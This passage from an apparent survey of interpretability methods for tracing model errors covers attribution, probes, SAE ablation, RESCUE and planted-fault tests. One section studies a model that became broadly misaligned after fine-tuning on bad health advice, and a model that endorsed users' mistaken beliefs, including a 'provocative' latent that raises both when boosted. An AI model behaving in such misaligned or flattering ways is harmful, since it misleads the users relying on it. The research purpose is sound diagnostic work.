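A high ratio of the second term to the first can be a sign that an attribution estimate is inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component for which this ratio exceeded 0.3. This caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flagged estimates were not that far off. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by attribution, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An investigator who ablated only the top 20 components by attribution would have missed this head, but the check would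 have flagged it because its ratio was 1.32.

### Comparing good and bad completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to shortlist latents and then tested each one. They first studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other areas too. They chose prompts that sometimes led to acceptable answers and sometimes to misaligned ones, and sampled 35 pairs of completions. Each pair had one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

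For each latent, they subtracted its attribution for the good completion $C'$ from its attribution for the bad completion $C$. The activations over the prompt are the same in both cases, because the model reads the prompt before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Latents that make both completions more likely mostly cancel out, as shared features do in the margin between two classes. Averaging over the prompt's tokens and all the pairs reduces noise from any one choice of words.

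The researchers steered with each of the 100 latents with the largest differences, which means adding or subtracting the latent's direction in the activations while the model writes. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model to see whether the answers improved, and boosted it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the answers.

As a comparison, they tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger. A latent can be more active in a misaligned model without causing the misalignment. Comparing activations can also miss a cause, for example when a latent acts at token positions outside the comparison, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026)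 found with probes. Attribution also requires only one model to select the latents, although the steering tests used a second.

In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Attribution using 148 pairs of completions again selected more latents that changed the behaviour.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Boosting it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either shortlist. The words it promoted most included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activated it most were long political arguments. The model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text when the latent was boosted, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

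Those percentages come from raising the latent's activation in a model that had behaved well. They show that the latent can produce both faults, but not how much of the original misbehaviour it caused. A latent for an extreme tone might also make many kinds of answer worse without being the specific reason the model endorsed a mistaken belief.

### Tracing the first wrong token

A single wrong token can make a calculation or computer program incorrect. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for such tokens in failures on four standard benchmarks and compared each with a correct alternative. The difference between the two tokens' logits is a classifier's margin, with tokens as the classes.

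The study used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the gap back to the prompt. Its version of the method multiplies each activation by a gradient, with modified rules for steps such as attention. Adding up the results at each position gives every word in the prompt a score for how much it pushed the model towards the wrong token. The explanations therefore refer to words and layers rather than named features.

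Finding a suitable pair of tokens, one wrong and one correct alternative, was the hardest part. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to lead the model to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, so the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

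| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Failures with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the team could not find a suitable alternative token for about two thirds of the failures. In those cases, the model may have been unable to finish the task, or the mistake may have built up over several steps. The strict rule keeps the comparisons clear but limits the results to the minority of failures that a single token could repair.

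Among the clean cases, scores for the words in the prompt explained most of the failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common problem was that a relevant word had too little influence. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma, although it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. In other cases, an irrelevant word had too much influence. When asked to write code that finds the even digits between two numbers given in either order, Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at the first number instead of the smaller one, largely because of the text "(a" earlier in the prompt.

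The team studied 57 failures across IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and could see the cause of 34 in the scores for words in the prompt. Tracing the scores layer by layer explained some of the other 23. In one, the model should have written an opening bracket but wrote "First". The evidence for the bracket was stronger at layer 16, but the evidence for "First" became stronger in later layers.

Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained after both steps. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the calculation $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The fault was in the multiplication, not in any misleading word in the prompt. The team suggests that explaining this error would require tracing individual neurons, which their analysis combined into one score per position.

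Whether a heatmap explains a failure is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussion, they agreed on 88% of a larger set of EvalPlus cases.

A masking test was more objective. In 60 failures, the team hid the highest-scoring words one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked and took an average of 1.7 words. With scores from an ordinary gradient, it took 3.7 words and failed in 3.3% of cases. The hidden words clearly influenced the error, but hiding them might not produce a correct answer, because the model could switch to another wrong token.

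### Switching off the source of recurring arithmetic errors

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of arithmetic failure that word scores don't explain. They searched Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for components that make a model repeat the same mistake. Each component is a row of weights in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Each row produces one number, so switching it off is the same as zeroing a neuron-like feature.

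For each model, the team built five sets of 100 math word problems. Each set varied the names and numbers in one type of problem that the model usually got wrong, such as averaging scores after dropping the lowest.

RESCUE does not use attribution. It gives every row a switch and learns which switches to turn off while the model's weights stay fixed:

1. The first stage rewards settings that make corrected answers more likely without making the model's existing right answers less likely.
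2. The model then writes its own answers with the chosen rows off, and reinforcement learning adjusts the switches according to how good those answers are.
3. Finally, the method turns rows back on if the accuracy holds up without switching them off.

The table gives average accuracy over the five sets. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the rows they had found with the original wording.

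| Model | Rows switched off | Original wording, before | Original wording, after | Reworded, before | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.26–0.44% | 1.8% | 89.0% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60–0.74% | 19.6% | 94.2% | 28.6% | 74.8% |

To check that the choice of rows mattered, the team repeated the optimisation starting from ten random sets with the same number of rows, for two types of problem per model. Average accuracy with the random sets was between 0% and 13.5%, and the best single result was 30%. RESCUE reached 90–95% on the same problems. Switching off an arbitrary small part of the network therefore does not explain the improvement.

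The high scores still overstate how well the method would repair new mistakes, because each set of 100 includes the 80 problems the team used to find the rows. The drop after rewording also suggests that many of the rows found in Qwen3-8B mattered only for particular phrasing. When the team searched again using the reworded problems, accuracy on two of Qwen3-8B's sets rose to 95%.

GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics, is a fairer measure because its test problems were not used in the search. Switching off rows found from a mixture of errors raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80% to 84% and Llama's from 73% to 76%. Retraining only those rows instead raised accuracy to 91% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 88% but lowered Llama's to 50%. The located rows are therefore a useful place to repair the models.

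The rows the search selects may not be where the mistake originates. The search accepts any set of rows whose removal leads to right answers, and removing a row might compensate for a fault elsewhere. In discussing repairs, Barez and colleagues similarly argue that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

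A feature that predicts an error may be of little use for fixing it. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both uses with Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems. They read its SAE latents at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code. One latent predicted wrong programs with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that the latent flags:

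$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Tahimic and Cheng describe this as reliable detection, but the model's low success rate inflates the F1 score. Only 29.9% of its programs passed their tests, so flagging every program as incorrect would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The latent's AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are, was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

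The latent used for corrections was a different one, which was active more often before correct programs. Constantly adding its direction to the activations fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the same success rate, that would fix about 28 of every 1,000 programs and break about 44.

The latent did matter for writing code. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write in the latent's direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. A feature can be necessary for correct answers even if strengthening it does not fix wrong ones.

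Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the first latent predicts an error. But with a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, that latent would flag about 98% of all programs, including nearly all the correct ones, so selective steering would do almost as much damage as constant steering. Selective steering needs a detector that leaves most correct programs unflagged.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of these hazards and missed 79, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The team had trouble using the model's internal information to correct the missed hazards. They repeated part of the test on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in named concepts.

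| Model and change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, raise 20 SAE latents linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, shift activations towards those of detected hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, shift activations in a random direction | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Steerling, suppress concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

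The second row shows the best result, which still left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The random shift is only an approximate control for this result, because the team tested the random shift at half the strength. They also calculated the successful direction from the same cases they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

The gap between detection and correction is probably smaller than these figures suggest. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised which cases the physician had written would have an AUROC of about 83%. The team counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained certain keywords, and a better way of reading the answers raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the team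 trained its SAE on the text of only 400 cases, and that SAE had 1,455 latents active per token.

Even a perfect error detector would not show what kind of improvement a model needs. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes of four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by the stage at which they occurred. In one example, a model mistook a palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and answered that it was in Beijing, so it needs better recognition. In another, a model recognised a moth correctly but gave the wrong native region, so it needs better factual knowledge.

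The team checked whether each model could recognise the picture's subject, and whether it could answer once the question named the subject. They then trained probes to predict the outcome of each check from activations recorded before the model began its answer. The table gives the probes' average area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The score for guessing depends on how common each outcome is.

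| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| The image is too degraded, rather than the subject unfamiliar | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| The model answers correctly once it has recognised the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Naming the subject would correct the answer | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 comes from images that the team deliberately blurred or otherwise degraded, so ordinary bad photographs may be harder to detect. The last row matters most for choosing a repair. It separates facts that the model can recall with a better question from facts that it cannot recall either way, and the activations were almost no help in telling the two apart.

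When the probes predicted a failure, the team matched the remedy to the type of failure. GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the subject, reworded the question or supplied the missing fact, and the original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came from GPT-5 supplying facts, so the result depends heavily on outside knowledge. Still, it shows that internal features can help decide when to ask for help and what help to ask for, without being edited.

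## Testing whether a suspected feature causes the error

The weights in a model's own last layer give each feature's exact effect on a logit, so that effect doesn't need testing. A probe's weights are weaker evidence, because the model doesn't use the probe to reach its answer. A feature in an earlier layer has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on all the layers after it. Even in the last layer, the weight doesn't explain why a feature was active. The feeder feature, for example, might have responded to red flowers.

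### Why a probe's weights can't identify a cause

Researchers often choose features whose activations correlate with an error, then ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen prove that such correlations generally can't determine the effect of ablation.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same value on every prompt in the data. The model's output could then be any of the functions

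$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The part in brackets is zero on every prompt, so all these models give the same outputs on the data. But raising $x_1$ by one unit while $x_2$ stays fixed changes the output by $t$. If $t$ is 0, the first feature has no effect, if $t$ is 1, it has the whole effect, and if $t$ is −3, raising it lowers the output. We can't find $t$ from correlations, probe weights or comparisons of averages, because these are the same for every $t$.

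The same ambiguity arose earlier with the feeder's glass bottle and red base, where only the sum of the two weights affected predictions. The proof extends it to nonlinear models and to any statistic of the observed activations and outputs. If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the data are consistent with an effect of any size and sign. The proof assumes that adding a linear function to one candidate model gives another acceptable candidate, so stronger assumptions about the model could narrow the range of possible effects.

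Guo, Li and Chen compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group. The activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten independent directions, while a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. The edits the researchers tested lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the prompts varied. More prompts would cover more directions, but anyone who has the model can avoid this problem by computing gradients.

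*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a related fault in probes for named concepts. Such probes often classify examples accurately while relying heavily on patterns that accompany the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### Where the probe's prediction goes wrong

A linear probe can still predict the effect of an edit. The investigator multiplies the probe's slope by the average size of the edit, which gives the probe-implied change $\rho$. The first-order effect of the edit is

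$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts. Guo, Li and Chen show that the difference always splits into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

They give a small example of each term, in which the other two are zero.

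| Source of the difference | Activations | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response, $s$ | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 |
| Features that vary together, $c$ | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit size linked to sensitivity, $e$ | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the example for $s$, the straight line between the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the example for $c$, the probe attributes the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$.

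The term $e$ matters for ablation because ablation makes a larger edit when a feature is more active. In the example, setting $x$ to zero changes nothing when $x$ is already 0. When $x$ is 2, the edit is −2 and the slope is 1. The product of edit and slope averages −1 over the two cases. The probe instead gives −0.5, which is the average edit (−1) times a slope of 0.5.

This last example also shows the weakness of linear estimates described earlier. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average, so the probe happens to be right and the gradient's estimate is twice the true effect. Testing either estimate requires making the edit and running the model.

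### How well gradients and probes predict an ablation

Guo, Li and Chen compared the two predictions with real ablations in four language models. The tasks included naming capitals, giving the last letter of a word and doing simple sums. They set each SAE latent's activation to zero in turn and checked whether the probability of the answer rose or fell.

| Model | Gradient predicted the right direction | Probe predicted the right direction |
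|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results look worse than guessing because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token's activations, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there, even if the latent had an effect at an earlier token. Averaging over all tokens removed most of these predictions. But the direction the averaged probes predicted still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

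Gradients were less reliable for predicting the size of an effect. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. Large edits also made the estimates less accurate. When the team steered with a latent at five times its highest observed activation, the gradient estimate was wrong by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the latents they had selected with a statistical importance test.

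One of their examples shows that a top-ranked feature can have less effect on a prediction than a lower-ranked one. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the importance test ranked first changed this to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The team picked this example afterwards as an illustration. In a broader comparison across 28 combinations of model and task, sets of latents chosen by gradient always had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. Their advantage over sets chosen by the importance test was less certain, with larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations.

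### Editing the input

Ablating a feature tests what happens after it becomes active. The investigator has to change the input to find out what activated it. If removing the feeder from a photograph lowers the feeder feature's activation and corrects the label, the result supports the explanation that the feeder activates the feature and the feature causes the wrong label.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues took a sentence that the model had labelled positive, chose a feature that one of its words activated, and replaced that word with one that pushed the same feature in the negative direction. For example, changing "likable" to "irritating" in "something likable about the marquis" lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. These swaps changed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse decision layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

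The difference suggests that the sparse layer's features better indicate what affects its answer. But almost any competent sentiment model would rate the sentence as more negative with "irritating" added, whichever features it used. A useful control would be to insert negative words chosen without using the feature.

The team's edits to photographs avoid this weakness, because the added pattern should not affect the right answer. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The same edits sometimes worked on the dense model too. These examples show that an added pattern can cause an error, but the team made the images by hand and doesn't report how often the edits succeeded.

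*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated a stricter version for text. A language model suggests surface patterns, such as the word "never", and writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method keeps a pattern only if it accompanies a label in two separate parts of the training data. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often to examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.

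For an original text $x$, its rewritten version $x'$ and the associated label $k$, the measured effect is

$$\Delta p = p(k \mid x') - p(k \mid x)$$

The pattern passes if removing it lowers the label's probability by more than a set minimum, on average, and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on classifiers trained on MultiNLI. They confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with the label "contradiction." Both models were trained on the same data, so examining correlations in that data could not have revealed this difference. On sentiment classification, they confirmed none of the suspected patterns, and correcting for those patterns did not help.

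When several patterns appear in one text, the method usually removes them together, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. The rewriting may also change something that neither the code nor the second model checks. The test identifies a pattern in the text but not the feature inside the classifier that responds to it. Recording the suspected feature's activation before and after each edit would show whether it responds to the pattern.

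### Comparing the feature with a fair control

Any large enough change to a network can alter its answers, so the investigator has to compare the effect of changing the suspected feature with the effect of changing others. RESCUE, for example, compared its chosen rows of weights with random sets of the same size. For SAE latents, though, a random set of the same size is a very weak comparison, because most latents are inactive on any one input and ablating an inactive latent does nothing.

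A fairer control edits random features that are active on the same input and changes the activations by a similar amount. Guo, Li and Chen similarly divided each effect by the size of the edit, and latents chosen by gradient still had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe weight.

Testing many features also produces false positives. If an investigator tests 8,192 features that have no effect, and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, about 410 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring causal effects doesn't solve this. It proposes using knockoffs, which are artificial features that have the same correlations as the original ones but no link of their own to the outcome. The number of knockoffs that pass estimates how many original features passed by chance. A simpler precaution is to choose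 the features on one set of errors and test them on another.

### Compensation and redundant features

Ablating a feature can have little effect even when the feature contributed to the error. Suppose a feature in a middle layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the wrong answer. When the investigator ablates it, a later layer compensates by adding 1.5 from another source. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the feature looks unimportant.

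To check for this, the investigator can store the later layers' activations during a normal run, then ablate the feature while holding those layers at their stored values. In the example, the logit would fall by the full 2.0. A larger fall than in the ordinary ablation is a sign of compensation. A smaller fall means that much of the feature's effect passes through the later layers. Ablating a feature in the last layer can't cause this kind of compensation, because there are no later layers to respond.

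Suppressing a feature can fail to reveal its contribution when other features support the same prediction. Flovik found an SAE latent that responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because the network could still recognise a church from features such as stained glass and steeples. The latent may have contributed to the "church" logit in every image with a tower without being necessary for the prediction.

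The amount of redundancy depends on how the network was trained. When Flovik trained networks in batches of 8 to 16 images, he could reduce accuracy on any class to near zero by suppressing its main latent. With batches of 64 to 128, this worked for only some classes. In a few cases, accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered as he suppressed the latent more strongly, so testing only one strength could be misleading.

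If ablating one feature has little effect, the investigator can ablate related features together, as the study of aircraft latents recommended, or activate the feature alone.

### Errors that come from the SAE

If the suspected feature is an SAE latent, part of a measured effect may come from the SAE instead of the model. The simplest check is to rebuild the activations from the latents without ablating any. If the wrong answer changes, reconstruction error caused the change. An investigator can avoid this effect by adding the reconstruction error back, so that the edit changes only the latent's part of the activations.

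Reconstruction error also complicates attribution graphs, which researchers use to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies TopK SAEs, a common type that scores every latent, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. A standard attribution graph estimates how an ablation changes the scores but assumes that the same latents stay active.

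Suppose $k$ is 2 and three latents have scores of 0.90, 0.52 and 0.50. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the middle score to 0.48. The latent that scored 0.52 then drops to zero and the one that scored 0.50 becomes active, so a change of 0.04 in one score changes two activations by about 0.5 each. The graph instead predicts that the second latent will stay active at 0.48 and the third will stay at zero.

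In five public pairs of SAEs for small language models, ablating one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, the median error of the graph's predictions was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Choosing the active latents again from the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

In Li's test, the corrected graph was nevertheless worse at predicting changes in the model's preference for the right verb form, such as "is" or "are".

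| Prediction | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Corrected graph | 0.285 |

The latents that switched on or off represented a larger change than occurred in the model. In the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but this test held the reconstruction error fixed. Much of the switching therefore reflects the SAE's cutoff rather than the model's computation. An explanation such as "this latent switched on and caused the wrong prediction" may be wrong even if the graph predicts the latents correctly.

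The results cover very small models and one language task, and the problem depends on the type of SAE. The standard graph had an error of only 0.075 for an SAE that keeps every positive score. Li also timed 48 interventions at one position, which scaled each of 16 latents to 0%, 50% and 90% of its activation. On a graphics card, rerunning the model for these interventions was faster than using the corrected graph. An investigator with a short list of suspected features can therefore test them directly by rerunning the model.

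### Repeating the test with another SAE

Because an SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting point, a finding about one latent may not hold after retraining. Flovik trained ten SAEs on the same network, varying the starting point and the order of the training data. Each learned a different set of latents, but suppressing the main latent for a class reduced accuracy in almost the same way each time, and the same classes were the hardest to suppress. So the conclusion about how strongly a class relied on its main feature was more stable than the latents themselves. The conditions were easy, however, because the ten classes were distinct and each usually had one dominant latent.

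Connections between latents were less stable. Li tried to rebuild one SAE's attribution graph from that of another SAE trained with a different seed. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared size, when the second SAE could use all its latents, but only 47% when it was limited to its active ones. Much of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. Only 20% of the latents matched the direction of a single latent in the other SAE closely enough, so an investigator may have to look for a group of latents instead of an exact counterpart.

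Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that a latent represents just one pattern, because the SAEs may all make the same mistake. In toy models with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs mixed correlated features. If beaks and feeders often appeared together, the latent for beaks could include part of the feeder feature. Ablating that latent would remove some of the evidence from both.

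### Planting a fault to test the method

Nobody knows how many shortcuts a method has missed on a real network, so researchers can test the method on a network they have deliberately trained to have a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if making the same change to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that one class. In the fault-free networks used for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

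Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers already suspected them and looked at images that contained them. They were unreliable for the blur, and heatmaps of images without the signal gave little indication that anything was wrong. Heatmaps also produced false alarms. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the dog photographs, ordinary gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so a bright patch over the tag was not evidence that the network used it.

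The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a direction in the activations that represents a named concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they included them as concepts, but missed the blur. When they used only medical concepts, TCAV's results for faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

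| Explanation shown | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty network. People who had both also rated the sound network lower than people without a warning did, so some of their caution was general suspicion.

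*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect shortcuts nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues did not test decision-layer weights or neural PCA. Neural PCA revealed unsuspected shortcuts in ImageNet, such as the bird feeder, but those networks had no planted faults, so the number of shortcuts it missed is unknown.

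A more recent test uses planted features instead of planted shortcuts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trains SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known. One SAE learned latents whose directions all matched real features. The paper explains that such a match isn't enough, because the SAE may not activate the latent when the feature is present. It therefore activates one true feature at a time, ablates the matching latent and calculates the ablation specificity:

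$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the intended feature's output}}{\text{average change in the other features' outputs}}$$

If the intended output falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.05 on average, the specificity is 0.8/0.05 = 16. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the intended output about as much as the others.

An investigator can adapt these tests to a real project by adding a visible tag to the images in one class and training a second network on the altered data. Colleagues who don't know about the tag can examine both networks with the usual method. The test shows whether they find the tag and whether they wrongly report a shortcut in the unaltered network.

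### A checklist for a suspected feature

Few investigations will need every test below. The rows on later layers apply only to features before the last layer, and those on SAEs apply only to latents.

| Test | What a pass looks like | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the feature's part of the margin in the original last layer | The feature supplies much of the wrong answer's lead | Why the feature was active, and whether it is a shortcut or a suppressor that corrects for another feature |
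| Estimate the effect of an earlier feature with gradients | The feature ranks among those that most favour the wrong answer | Whether the estimate holds for a full ablation |
| Ablate the feature and run the model | The wrong answer loses much of its lead, or the right answer replaces it | Whether other features would have done the same, as in the narrow bee example |
| Ablate random active features by a similar amount | The suspected feature has a clearly larger effect | Whether it stood out by chance among many candidates |
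| Repeat the ablation on new errors | The effect is similar on errors that played no part in choosing the feature | Whether it also holds for other kinds of input |
| Remove only the suspected pattern from the input | The feature's activation falls and the error disappears | Whether the edit changed something else, or the pattern also acted through other features |
| Add the pattern to unrelated inputs | The feature's activation rises and the same wrong answer appears | How many naturally occurring errors the pattern causes |
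| Hold later layers fixed during the ablation | The effect is about the same as in an ordinary ablation | Whether redundant features still hide part of the feature's role |
| Rebuild the activations without ablating a latent | The model gives the same wrong answer as before | What information the reconstruction error contains |
| Repeat the test with SAEs trained from other seeds | Latents for the same pattern have similar effects | Whether all the SAEs mix the same correlated features |
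| Apply the whole method to a planted fault and a sound network | Investigators who don't know about the fault find it and raise no false alarm | Whether they would find a subtler fault or one with no visible location |
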